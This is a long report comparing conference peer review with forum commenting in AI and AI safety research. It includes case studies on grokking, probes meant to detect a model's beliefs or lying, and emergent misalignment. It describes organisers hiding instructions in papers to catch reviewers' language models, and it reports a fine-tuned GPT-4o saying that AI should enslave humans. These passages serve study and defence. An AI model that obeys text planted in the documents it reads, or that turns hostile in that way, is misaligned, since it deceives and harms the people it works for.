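ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026, according to Bianchi and colleagues. Wei and colleagues report that NeurIPS submissions grew from 1,678 in 2014 to 17,491 in 2024. ICML's submissions roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026.

Conferences have handled the growth in submissions mainly by finding more reviewers, so the workload per person has grown much less than the number of papers. In 2014, NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers for about 6,000 reviews, or roughly four each. ICML 2026 had about 17,000 reviewers for more than 24,000 papers. If each paper got three or four reviews, each reviewer wrote between four and six on average.

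The new reviewers are often less experienced. At ICLR 2020, 47% of reviews came from people who put themselves in the lower two of four categories of experience. Wang and colleagues found that the least experienced reviewers gave an average score of 4.7 and the most experienced 3.7. In earlier years, the least confident reviewers also gave higher scores than the most confident. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts are tougher because they are sure of the weaknesses they find. Newcomers are therefore probably more lenient than experts toward a paper with a subtle error, though they didn't disagree with their fellow reviewers any more than experts did.

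Haste may have a similar effect. At NeurIPS 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and more favourable, and the reviewers were less confident in them.

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that the conference's growth had made decisions more arbitrary between 2014 and 2021. But reviewers could disagree as often as before and still catch fewer errors. The number of mistakes the model flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose when the model read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't explain the whole increase. Overstretched reviewers might be one cause, but hurried authors and more complicated papers could have had the same effect.

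### AI-written reviews and invented references

Some reviewers now use language models to write their reviews. Huang cites an estimate that models wrote or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share seems to have risen since. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, examined 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and judged 21% to be entirely AI-generated, according to *Скандал в света на ИИ* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

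Pangram has a commercial interest in the subject, and its detector must make some errors. If its 21% figure is right and the AI-generated reviews were spread randomly across papers, a paper with four reviews had about a 61% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.79⁴). Pangram's Bradley Emi said that AI-generated reviews tend to give higher scores.

ICML 2026 had one review policy that banned language models and another that allowed reviewers limited use of them. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the papers telling a model to include certain phrases in its review. According to argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical blog post, the organisers flagged about 800 reviews, checked each one by hand and rejected about 500 papers by the reviewers responsible. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that about 2% of authors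 were caught.

The trap worked only if a reviewer gave the file to a model and left the phrases in its output. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the responding reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, so the organisers probably caught only a small part of this use. They rejected those 500 papers because of how their authors had behaved as reviewers, so the rejections are not evidence of the research's quality.

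The survey was part of an experiment that Dudík (2026) describes in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of the two policies. The assigned policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks that AI use is harmless. Many people under the ban used a model anyway, and 36.5% of respondents under the permissive policy admitted to doing something it forbade, so the two groups' behavior differed less than their policies did. The experiment also didn't measure whether reviewers found errors, and a group that missed more of them could still give the same average scores.

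Language models can also improve reviews. Wei and colleagues cite a study at ICLR 2025 in which 26.6% of reviewers revised their reports after a model suggested improvements, often making them more substantive. Those reviewers had already read the paper and formed an opinion, and letting a model form the opinion is riskier. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Auckland had models review ICLR papers ten times each, and even the most consistent model gave the same scores every time for only 56.5% of the papers.

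Authors leave AI errors in their papers too. Voss reports that GPTZero, which makes a competing detector, found more than 50 hallucinations, or details made up by a model, in submissions to ICLR 2026. Several human reviewers had missed them. Semafor mentions another conference whose papers contained hundreds of apparently invented citations. These counts don't give a rate, but they show that reviewers miss invented references just as arXiv's moderators do. Readers can't rely on an accepted paper to have fewer of them than a preprint.

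The argmin post argues that conference review has already become meaningless and calls the accepted papers a random subset of the submissions. That goes further than the evidence. In a 2021 experiment, review committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had decided at random, although nobody has repeated the experiment since AI-written reviews became common.

### Preprints and anonymous review

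Authors who post a preprint give up some of the anonymity that conferences try to protect. *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports that 36% of surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 (269 of 753) admitted searching online for their assigned papers, as did 42% (41 of 97) at EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation.

Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had searched may have been less willing to respond. Reviewers also came across papers without searching for them. When Rastogi and colleagues asked ICML reviewers about assigned papers that were on arXiv, the reviewers had already come across the paper in 8.4% of cases. The figure was 10.9% for papers from the ten highest-ranked groups of institutions and 7.2% for the rest.

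Knowing who wrote a paper may affect whether it is accepted. Tran and colleagues checked whether area chairs at ICLR 2020 were more likely to accept papers that were on arXiv than others with the same average reviewer score. For papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell combined, being on arXiv was equivalent to an extra 0.67 points in the average score. In their model, this made the odds of acceptance about six times as high, with a 95% interval from about two to 18 times. The advantage was 0.05 points for other top-ten universities and 0.08 points for institutions outside the top ten, and neither was statistically significant.

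The 0.67 is probably too high. Tran and colleagues chose these three universities because area chairs had already seemed to favour them in the same year's data, and choosing the most striking cases tends to exaggerate an effect. Authors may also have posted their better papers, and an area chair could recognise a paper's quality even when its average score didn't reflect it.

The ICML data don't show the same pattern. Rastogi and colleagues found that papers posted on arXiv had a different acceptance rate from those that weren't, but the gap was about the same whatever the rank of the authors' institution. If famous names on preprints generally swayed decisions, the gap should have been wider for papers from the highest-ranked institutions.

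Banning preprints during review would protect anonymity better, but authors would lose the speed and visibility they get from posting early. Rastogi and colleagues suggest a milder rule, under which authors would give the submitted version a different title and a reworded abstract. A reviewer might still find the preprint, but would be less sure that it was the same paper.

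## What open comments catch and miss

A conference finds readers for the probe paper. If the team posts its result on LessWrong instead, they depend on open commenting, the public criticism that readers choose to post. Someone could point out the reused test questions within an hour, or nobody might ever notice them.

### How the forums handle criticism

Each reply appears beneath the comment it answers, so a reader can follow an argument from the start. Readers can cast a karma vote on whether a comment deserves attention and a separate agreement vote on whether they think it is right. Users with more karma have stronger votes, and anyone can cast an extra-strong one.

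Karma and agreement scores can be far apart. In a 2026 entry in *Q Home's Shortform*, a running page of notes on LessWrong, Q Home (2022) complained that too few people discuss alignment ideas that go beyond today's AI methods, and proposed that LessWrong pay people to discuss them. The entry had 36 karma but an agreement score of only 4. Readers apparently thought the complaint was worth seeing, whether or not they agreed with it.

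Authors can edit posts and comments at any time, and LessWrong puts an asterisk next to the date of an edited comment. Many authors also label their changes. In a LessWrong debate about academic publishing, a professor suggested that researchers who stay on the forums protect themselves from competitors. A commenter objected that this accused people of a hidden motive. The professor added a clarification, marked as an edit, and the commenter replied that the accusation had been plainer before the change. Readers can tell roughly what happened only because both people mentioned the edit. arXiv keeps every version of a paper, so it is easier to see exactly what changed.

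Authors don't have to answer comments, and a post stays up even if its author ignores an objection. Many do answer, because readers can see an unanswered objection directly below the post.

Once a year, LessWrong users also nominate older posts, review them and vote on which have lasting value. In the review of posts from 2021, people could also nominate alignment research published elsewhere, though one of the site's developers admitted that the team hadn't promoted this much. The delay gives readers time to see whether an idea proved useful, but an error can mislead people for a year or more before anyone is asked to look at the post again. A post that attracted little interest may never be nominated.

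### Comments on preprint servers

arXiv has no comment section, and it is unclear how often outsiders use the one that ICLR has offered on OpenReview.

Better figures exist for biology and medicine, where the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv both have comment sections. In *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints*, Carneiro and colleagues (2023) found that only 7.3% of preprints posted in 2020 had received a comment by March 2021. The median comment in their sample was 43 words long, and the comments most often contained criticisms, corrections or suggestions.

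A comment box doesn't produce much criticism by itself. LessWrong's readers visit partly to argue, and its voting system rewards them for it, so posts there probably get comments more often than biology preprints do. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully anyone checked a post, because twenty people can discuss what a probe would mean for AI safety without anyone asking where its test questions came from.

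Even experienced researchers can fail to start a discussion. One safety researcher had a paper accepted at a leading conference on AI theory. It proved that a certain kind of agent would not try to kill everyone if one of its parameters was set high enough. His Alignment Forum post about the paper got 22 upvotes and one comment. He thought the result deserved much more attention, but admitted that the example sounded like a personal grievance.

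### What commenters can add

Commenters choose what to read, so someone who objects to a probe experiment may have built similar probes for years. A conference might have assigned the paper to a reviewer who hadn't. Readers can also judge from a commenter's earlier posts whether that person knows the subject, although many people on LessWrong use pseudonyms.

The argument is also public, so if the probe team answers an objection badly, a third person can say so, and later readers can judge the exchange. Most journals keep such exchanges private, though the ICLR conference makes them public.

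Commenting has no deadline either. A conference reviewer has a few weeks and can't take into account what researchers find the following year. On LessWrong, someone can return to a post when new evidence appears. People were still adding to the debate about academic publishing long after it began, and one apologised for a "zombie reply".

One researcher compared the peer reviews of his paper, which included a forecast of growth, with the comments on LessWrong. He said that neither were better in every respect, but only commenters on LessWrong and Twitter had raised the objection that later proved strongest, that growth would be faster than exponential. This is one author's account of one paper, but it shows that informal critics can catch something important that reviewers miss.

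Forum commenters also pay a lot of attention to how authors frame a result. If the team calls its probe a lie detector, a conference reviewer might ask for a second dataset and leave the name alone. A commenter is likely to ask whether a model trained to get sums wrong is lying at all, and whether the probe would work on a model that hid its intentions. In safety research, these questions can matter more than a second dataset, because people may rely on the probe to do what its name suggests.

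### Why careful criticism is uneven

The chance that somebody checks a forum post depends heavily on how many people see it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reader in 1,000 both checks the details of an experiment and comments on what they find. If readers act independently, the chance that a post with *n* readers gets at least one such comment is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each reader independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing an error and commenting on it, the chance that at least one does is 86% for a post with 2,000 readers and 10% for one with 100. Conferences spread scrutiny more evenly because they assign reviewers to obscure papers as well as popular ones.

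The same calculation shows why silence is hard to interpret. If nobody has criticised the probe post, perhaps several experts checked it and found nothing wrong, or perhaps no expert opened it. People seldom comment just to say that they looked for mistakes and found none, whereas conference reviewers have to submit a report whether or not they find any.

Commenters also have no power over publication. If a reviewer finds the reused questions, the area chair can reject the paper, so the team has a strong reason to rerun the experiment. A commenter can only try to persuade the team to do so. For example, a critique of Conjecture, an AI safety company, described its published research as low quality and recommended that it set up internal peer review. According to a philosopher who followed the dispute, the company called the critique a hit piece and declined to engage in detail.

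Commenters may also miss errors when they share the author's assumptions. The safety researcher with the overlooked theorem described how a community can persuade itself of a claim. Someone posts an intuitive reason to believe it, and readers decide it is worth looking into. After enough people have said so, the claim starts to sound plausible, and researchers begin work that takes it for granted. He pointed out that this can also happen with a false claim, because people can always find an intuition that supports one.

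He thought this had happened with the belief that advanced AI systems trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He considered that belief wrong, and no peer-reviewed paper or academic book had defended it. His example depends on his view of a disputed question. The general risk is real, but conference reviewers share assumptions too. Most of them are machine learning researchers, and the Alignment Journal's organisers complain that the conferences overvalue short-term gains in performance. A good check would use both outsiders to safety research, who may question its basic premises, and insiders, who may know which shortcuts make a safety result look better than it is.

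### Do comments engage with the details?

In a discussion of LessWrong's yearly review, an experienced alignment researcher said he had often complained about confused or poorly argued work in the field, but didn't expect a review process to help. Reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, which he thought unlikely. He wanted reviewers to examine the details, but expected them to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. He said commenters on the two forums were not very good at examining details, and that the typical commenter didn't know enough machine learning to do so for a technical paper.

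Another user suggested dividing reviews into two parts, one on whether the research matters and one on its methods. This user's impression was that academic reviewers cover both, while forum discussions cover importance at length but say little about methods. The researcher agreed that academic reviewers mostly concentrate on details. On importance, they often say only that a paper addresses a recognised problem and adds something new.

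A third participant objected that reviewers don't need to be better than authors, only to make different mistakes. The researcher accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch many problems. The objection is sound if their mistakes are independent. If an author and a reviewer each overlook one serious error in five, only one in 25 gets past both. When they have learned the same habits, they will tend to overlook the same errors, so the reviewer will catch fewer of those the author missed.

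There was also some disagreement about whether good reviews were missing or just private. The researcher had written several technical reviews as forum comments. But most of the work he was optimistic about was in papers, and he sent his feedback on those directly to the authors. He estimated that making it public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. One of LessWrong's developers added that some posts had received a detailed review in a private document before they appeared.

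Forum writers and academics both show drafts to colleagues, so the public comments on a post or preprint probably understate how much checking it has had. Readers have to take that private checking on trust.

The developer thought that detailed reviews are most useful soon after publication and broader ones a couple of years later, which suggests that the yearly review comes at the wrong time for finding errors. Neither side in the discussion had counted how many comments deal with methods. Someone could sample posts that report experiments, label each comment as about importance, framing or method, and do the same for ICLR reviews of similar papers. Wang and colleagues have already done part of the second task by sorting sentences from ICLR reviews by topic.

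### Can comments replace peer review?

Some forum users think the rest of science should copy them. A neuroscientist who had moved to writing on LessWrong called it far superior to a journal overall. He argued that experts discuss journal articles in private while everyone else waits for months, whereas the comments under a post give readers much more analysis in the same time. He said that people in neuroscience had proposed this kind of publishing in about 2003, partly to give reviewers credit for their work, but the field had not adopted it because of habit. He thought rigour was a separate matter, since a site could use tags to distinguish long, careful studies from quick notes.

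Tags would show readers what kind of document they were reading, but someone would still have to decide which studies deserved the label "careful".

Another researcher, who applies neuroscience to AI alignment, defended not publishing peer-reviewed papers by citing the time they take. He estimated that, for some projects, getting into a machine learning conference would at least halve the amount of research done. He also thought he had reached more neuroscientists through posts and conversations than he would have through papers. Sometimes, when he wrote to an author about a peer-reviewed article, the author told him he might be the first person, other than collaborators and referees, to have read it closely.

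A critic replied that his energy was unusual. The typical forum author doesn't contact people in other fields, and a young researcher without a publication record may find it hard to get their attention. The critic, who writes for both forums and journals, said that writing for review forced him to think more clearly. He thought people could easily believe they were making progress when a reviewer would quickly show that they had repeated earlier work or left a gap in the argument.

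The researcher whose theorem was overlooked made a broader case against relying on comments. Commenters often aren't experts, he wrote, and authors take them less seriously than reviewers because commenters can't stop publication. If an argument runs six replies deep without being resolved, the post stays up and hardly anyone reads the argument. He didn't claim to know which of these differences from peer review mattered. His main argument was that nearly every academic discipline has adopted peer review and many people have tried hard to design something better, so a small community should doubt its ability to outdo them.

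But wide adoption is weak evidence on this point. Most disciplines settled on their current form of review before online discussion was practical, and they keep it partly because universities and funders count reviewed papers. Computer scientists also departed from the usual practice by preferring conferences to journals. He also defined peer review broadly, to include cases where everyone with the technical expertise to understand a piece of work agrees that it is right, and gave the acceptance of general relativity as an example. On that definition, a long public argument among experts might count as peer review, and readers would need to check whether a given forum post has had one.

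He thought researchers should still look in the forums for claims that would be important if true, and then try to get those claims through review. He thought policymakers, who can't evaluate the arguments themselves, should wait for the reviewed version.

The philosopher who wrote about Conjecture compared academic review with forum comments in more detail. Journals and academic presses are independent of the movement whose ideas they assess, and they choose specialists as reviewers. Those reviewers are anonymous, so they can be blunt about a powerful author or funder. They also read the manuscript before publication, when an editor can still demand changes. On a forum, a named commenter may depend on the same few funders as the author, and knows that most readers sympathise with the author's aims. He noted that one of his own blog posts takes about four hours and gets no vetting, while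 an academic paper takes perhaps four months and gets intensive vetting.

He also offered evidence that review works. In a 2008 survey by Ware and Monkman, 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, and 89% said it had improved their last published paper. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that at four leading economics journals, papers with stronger referee recommendations later got more citations. Li and Agha (2015) found that among research proposals funded by America's National Institutes of Health, better review scores were associated with more publications and citations.

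The survey figures are opinions from people who succeeded in the system, though authors are well placed to say whether a referee improved their paper. The citation studies show that expert judgement predicts citations to some extent, but they don't compare reviewers with forum commenters, and karma might predict citations as well. Their findings also don't fully apply to machine learning, since Cortes and Lawrence found almost no relation between reviewers' judgements and citations among accepted NeurIPS papers.

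Much of this debate also compares forum posts with reviewed papers rather than preprints. Comments compare well with the email and social media posts that a preprint's critics have to use, but conference review is better when the reader needs to be sure that somebody has read the work.

### How much one early vote can matter

Karma affects which comments people read, so it matters whether readers vote independently. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias* with a randomised experiment on a social news site. Over five months, they gave a small random share of 101,281 new comments a single upvote, gave others a single downvote and left the rest alone. Because the votes were assigned at random, any later difference between the groups had to come from that first vote and not from the comments' quality.

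The first person to see a comment with the added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too, so if 5% of viewers would normally have upvoted, 6.6% now did. The effect built up as more people voted, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. An added downvote made some readers more likely to vote a comment down, but others responded by voting it up, and the final ratings were about the same as for untouched comments.

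LessWrong differs from the news site in ways that could make herding stronger or weaker. An early vote from an established user is worth more than one point. Pages can also list the top-scoring comments first, so an early vote affects both how many people see a comment and what they think of it. But the agreement vote lets readers express approval without raising a comment's karma, and people who read long technical posts may vote more thoughtfully than people reading the news. In the experiment, herding appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for information technology or economics.

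The 25% figure therefore shouldn't be applied directly to LessWrong. The experiment does show that a comment's score can depend partly on luck, which is a reason not to read much into a difference between, say, 20 and 25 karma. It doesn't show whether false comments score higher than true ones, because nobody in the study judged the comments' accuracy.

The theorem's author had a related complaint. His essay defending peer review mentioned the poor reception of his result, and the most upvoted comment disputed what he said about it. He replied that the comment contained errors anyone could verify and that the votes mystified him. He may have been wrong about the errors, but a reader who trusted the score would have had no reason to check.

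Conferences limit herding by asking reviewers to write their first reports separately, though they lose some of this independence in the discussion that follows.

### Paying for what comments lack

Some people, including Q Home, have proposed paying for better discussion on the forums themselves. An older suggestion was that a funder could set up a mailing list for academics in AI safety and award grants based on the discussions. The person who raised it then noted that online discussion may work as well as it does because no money depends on it, and that participants competing for grants might become more political.

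The Alignment Journal instead pays reviewers, to make sure that somebody qualified reads each paper. In April 2026 it published tentative plans for paid review and for what it called reviewer abstracts. One suggested scale started at $100 plus $20 a page, not counting appendices, which comes to $500 for a 20-page paper. An excellent review would earn double, each week saved before a four-week deadline would add $100, and writing the reviewer abstract would add $300.

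| Part of the payment | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for excellence | – | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The organisers thought it reasonable to pay a paper's reviewers an average of about $3,000 in total, since they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. A small journal can afford that rate, but for the more than 24,000 papers submitted to ICML in 2026, it would come to over $72 million.

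They had tried a cheaper version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at a cost of about $850 per paper. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to continue the conversation after the conference. The organisers wondered whether payment should depend on the whole exchange, though they couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline. When they reported this, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

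Payment may also cause new problems. Reviewers might dispute an editor's opinion of their work, and editors might favour friends. Paying by the page gives an editor on a budget a reason to prefer short papers, which the organisers consider partly good. Some of the best-qualified people, including most government researchers, can't accept the money, so the journal plans to let them direct it to a charity.

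The reviewer abstract addresses a weakness in each system. A conference reduces several reports to a decision to accept or reject, while a forum leaves readers to work through the whole argument. Under the journal's plan, one reviewer writes a few paragraphs, published next to the authors' abstract, explaining what the paper contributes, its weaknesses and who should read it. The authors don't have to agree with the text, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept it. The organisers had feared arguments over this at ODYSSEY but had very few.

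In one of the ODYSSEY examples, Rif Saurous reviewed Aryeh Brill's paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as they grow. The paper presents a mathematical model in which general abilities emerge abruptly once a system passes a certain size. Saurous explained that nothing in the model learns, and that it only calculates the best way to divide a fixed capacity between specialised and general skills. He also wrote that the paper doesn't explain why so many general skills appear at once, and that it remains unclear which parameter values are realistic. His text gives readers these cautions before they start the paper, so they don't have to find them in a comment thread.

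Reviewers will be anonymous while they assess a paper. If the journal accepts it, the journal will publish their names by default, and they can also sign the abstract. This gives them some protection during the review and some public credit afterwards. The organisers concede that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without being identified.

When researchers nominate themselves to review a publicly listed paper, the editors assess their expertise as they would anyone else's. The editors will usually invite no more than one reviewer suggested by the authors. The journal is also developing a tool that uses language models to find suitable reviewers in neighbouring fields. A bad suggestion from the tool does little harm because an editor can dismiss it. A drawback of public listing for authors is that people will be able to work out that a paper was rejected or withdrawn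 if the journal never publishes it.

The journal lets authors and reviewers use AI, but it plans to give reviewers a specialised AI report only after they have submitted their own first reports. If they saw it earlier, they might all concentrate on the problems the AI had found, much as an early vote can influence later voters. AAAI, a large AI conference, provided an AI report for each of the 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting, at a cost of less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reports above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. But 49.4% of reviewers said the AI missed things that people would catch, and only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation. The survey didn't test whether the errors the AI reported were real.

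The journal won't review most of what appears on the forums. Its editors want theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments whose importance doesn't depend on a particular model or dataset. They also welcome experiments that test a claim of that kind, as well as rigorous studies of misalignment in the most capable systems. They will turn down benchmark papers, as well as interpretability results that describe what is inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would probably decline the probe paper without sending it to a reviewer.

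That choice makes sense for a small journal, because conferences already review experiments. The journal also says it wants negative results, including counterexamples and refutations of published claims. One of its organisers says it doesn't yet plan to publish replications of experiments.

On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open to submissions from all authors. That day, the journal's website listed four papers under review and none published. Together, the four papers needed nine reviewers and had three. Two had no reviewers, including one on whether a panel of AI reviewers can keep an AI agent safe when none of the panel's members is trustworthy on its own. The website now calls the reviewer abstract a "review summary".

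The paper with the most reviewers, two out of three, was a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The journal normally requires a preprint, but it makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate preprint server doesn't allow. So if arXiv's rule on review articles keeps such a survey off the server, the journal can review it first and it can go on arXiv later.

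## Six results followed through comments and review

This section follows six results whose criticism is well enough documented to trace, five from AI safety and one from Apple. One is the grokking analysis that arXiv refused as a blog post and that later became a conference paper. The first two results date from 2022 and don't reflect current conditions, because arXiv's rules, the conferences and the models have all changed since then.

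### Grokking: from a refused post to an ICLR paper

Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* appeared on the Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022. They had trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. As usual in grokking, the network first memorised its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, learned to answer new ones.

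Their main claim was that they had worked out how the trained network does the sum. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that going all the way round takes care of the remainder. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The network combines the inputs *a* and *b* with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

For each possible answer *c*, it then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right remainder.

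They also claimed that the sudden jump hides gradual progress. Nanda disabled one component of this algorithm at successive points in training and found that the damage grew smoothly, starting well before the network got better at new questions.

The Alignment Forum thread has 18 comments, eight of them by Nanda. One reader caught a slip in the post, which said that the error on unseen questions stayed low during memorisation when it stayed high. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked how to tell apart two of the post's explanations. In one, training moves at random until it finds the general solution, and in the other, weak versions of that solution's parts exist almost from the start. Nanda agreed that the two were hard to distinguish and that the evidence was fairly weak.

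The most technical objection came from the user dsj, who argued that the sudden jump was a side effect of AdamW, a common procedure for adjusting a network's weights. In dsj's example, a model with 101 weights can fit its data by setting 100 of them to 1, which amounts to memorising, or by setting only the last one to 1, which is the general rule. AdamW moves all the weights at about the same speed, so it should reach the memorising solution first. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, should then move the model to the general rule, because the memorising weights have a larger overall size (a norm of √100 = 10, compared with 1).

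On 19 January 2023 dsj edited the comment to withdraw the argument. AdamW rescales the pressure on each weight by that pressure's typical past size, so weight decay doesn't favour the general rule in the way the example needed. dsj had also run the example, and the model never grokked. The comment is still the highest-scoring one in the thread by anyone other than Nanda. Anyone who read it before the edit would have seen a plausible objection without the withdrawal.

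Meanwhile, arXiv had rejected the analysis twice. Nanda first submitted a PDF printed from the post, then a version typeset in LaTeX, and got no explanation for the second rejection. One arXiv moderator reportedly liked the content, so the format was probably a large part of the reason.

Three more authors joined for the conference version. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) appeared on arXiv on 12 January 2023, and ICLR lists it as an oral presentation and a "top 25% paper". Nanda and colleagues go further than the post on Kokotajlo's question. They discuss the random-wandering explanation and say that the network instead makes continuous progress toward the general algorithm. It is unclear whether the comment influenced that passage.

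Nanda later posted a review of his own work under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. He wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, though it pushed some of the more interesting speculation into an appendix. He gave most of the credit to his co-author Lawrence Chan, who did almost all the work of meeting academic conventions. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reviewers and how much from adding a skilled co-author. Nanda also thought the paper's popularity on Twitter had done more than ICLR to make people aware of it, and that people tended to overrate the results.

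### Contrast-consistent search: accepted first, criticised later

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find out what a language model treats as true without giving it any correct answers. The first version appeared on arXiv on 7 December 2022, and ICLR accepted the paper as a poster for its 2023 conference.

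CCS takes a yes-or-no question and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model reads both, and a probe turns its internal activations into two probabilities, *p*₊ that the first text is true and *p*₋ that the second is. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

*L* = (*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. Burns and colleagues reported that CCS beat asking the model directly by about four percentage points on average, and that it kept working when a prompt pushed the model toward wrong answers.

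The result excited people who hoped to detect lying in AI systems. One LessWrong moderator later said he knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction.

In March 2023, Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reported new experiments with a modified version of the original paper's code. Roger had first put many questions to two of that paper's authors. Part of the original paper held up well. A single probe trained on all the tasks together did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS was finding something the tasks had in common.

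Other parts looked weaker. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with guessing, which gets 50%. Roger tried probes with random, untrained weights, and on some easy datasets they averaged 75%. They could beat 50% because the paper's scoring method let the tester swap every "true" and "false" if the accuracy was below 50%.

He also found that the probe wasn't unique. After training one, he trained another that couldn't use the same direction in the model's activations, and repeated this until he had 20. Their accuracy fell only slightly. In one test, it went from 92% to 91% after he removed the first direction. If 20 different probes all seem to detect truth, it is hard to say which of them, if any, tracks the model's beliefs.

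Finally, the paper's opening figure showed the probe giving neat, confident answers, but on the data used to train it. On new questions, Roger's probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2. A probe that ignored the question and always answered 0.4 would do as well as that:

(0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² + 0.4² = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2

One of the paper's authors replied under the post. He agreed that they had forgotten to say the figure used training data, and said they had fixed this in the final conference version and would soon fix it on arXiv. He disputed some of the interpretation. He thought going from 75% to 95% accuracy was a large margin because it cuts the errors to a fifth, and he said the paper had never claimed to find the only good direction. The next arXiv version is dated 2 March 2024, nearly a year after the exchange.

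Roger also warned that the original code contained major bugs, though he didn't say that the bugs had produced the main result. His rerun would have been much harder if Burns and colleagues hadn't released the code.

On 18 December 2023 Farquhar, Varma and colleagues posted a summary on the Alignment Forum of their preprint criticising CCS. They had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with CCS, and now thought it more than 95% likely that the method wouldn't directly help with alignment. Critics on the forum had already noticed that simpler methods did about as well. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this on a 70-billion-parameter model using k-means, a standard way of sorting data into groups.

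They also proved that a low loss doesn't depend on truth. Take any property *f* of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether it mentions a banana, and let the probe give

*p*₊ = *f* and *p*₋ = 1 − *f*

In the proof, the probe's two outputs for a text pair always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero. The proof doesn't show that the simple probes used in practice can represent every property it covers, so the paper also reports experiments. The researchers added the word "banana" to half of the text pairs and "shed" to the other half, and CCS often learned to detect which word had been added. When the texts included someone else's opinion, CCS tended to predict that opinion.

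Under the post, a commenter argued that the banana result made no sense. A probe that answers 1 whenever it sees "banana" gives *p*₊ = *p*₋ = 1, and the loss is then (1 + 1 − 1)² + 1² = 2, which is far too high for training to settle on. After some back and forth, the participants worked out that the probe instead gives 1 for "banana" with "Yes" and for "shed" with "No", and 0 otherwise. Its loss is zero, and when the tester combines its two outputs into a single answer, that answer depends only on whether the word is "banana". The commenter had found a gap in the explanation, not an error, and thought the paper should have addressed it.

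The forum post also describes a failed experiment, in which Farquhar and colleagues tried to show that CCS could pick up the mistaken beliefs of people with particular political views. Their results were inconsistent, perhaps because of a bug, but they still thought the idea behind the experiment was probably right.

The journal article *Still no lie detector for language models* similarly found that CCS and another method "fail to generalize in very basic ways". In January 2024, a researcher who spent about eight hours reviewing the CCS work for LessWrong's yearly review concluded that the paired texts, not the loss, explained most of the performance. The reviewer also found Burns's accompanying forum post substantially more nuanced than the CCS paper. In the post, Burns warned, for example, that CCS might find a feature that merely resembles truth.

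ICLR's reviewers had accepted a paper with an unlabelled figure and no comparison with random probes. Forum readers found both problems, but only because someone was willing to rerun the experiments. A team took about a year to find the more fundamental problem with the paper's loss function.

### Emergent misalignment: a journal's reviewers disagree

*Nature* publishes referees' reports for some papers, and those on emergent misalignment are unusually informative. The result first appeared in February 2025 as a preprint and a LessWrong post, and then at ICML that summer. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it further on a narrow set of examples in which the model wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards GPT-4o also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans.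 The effect disappeared when the examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as that it was for a security class.

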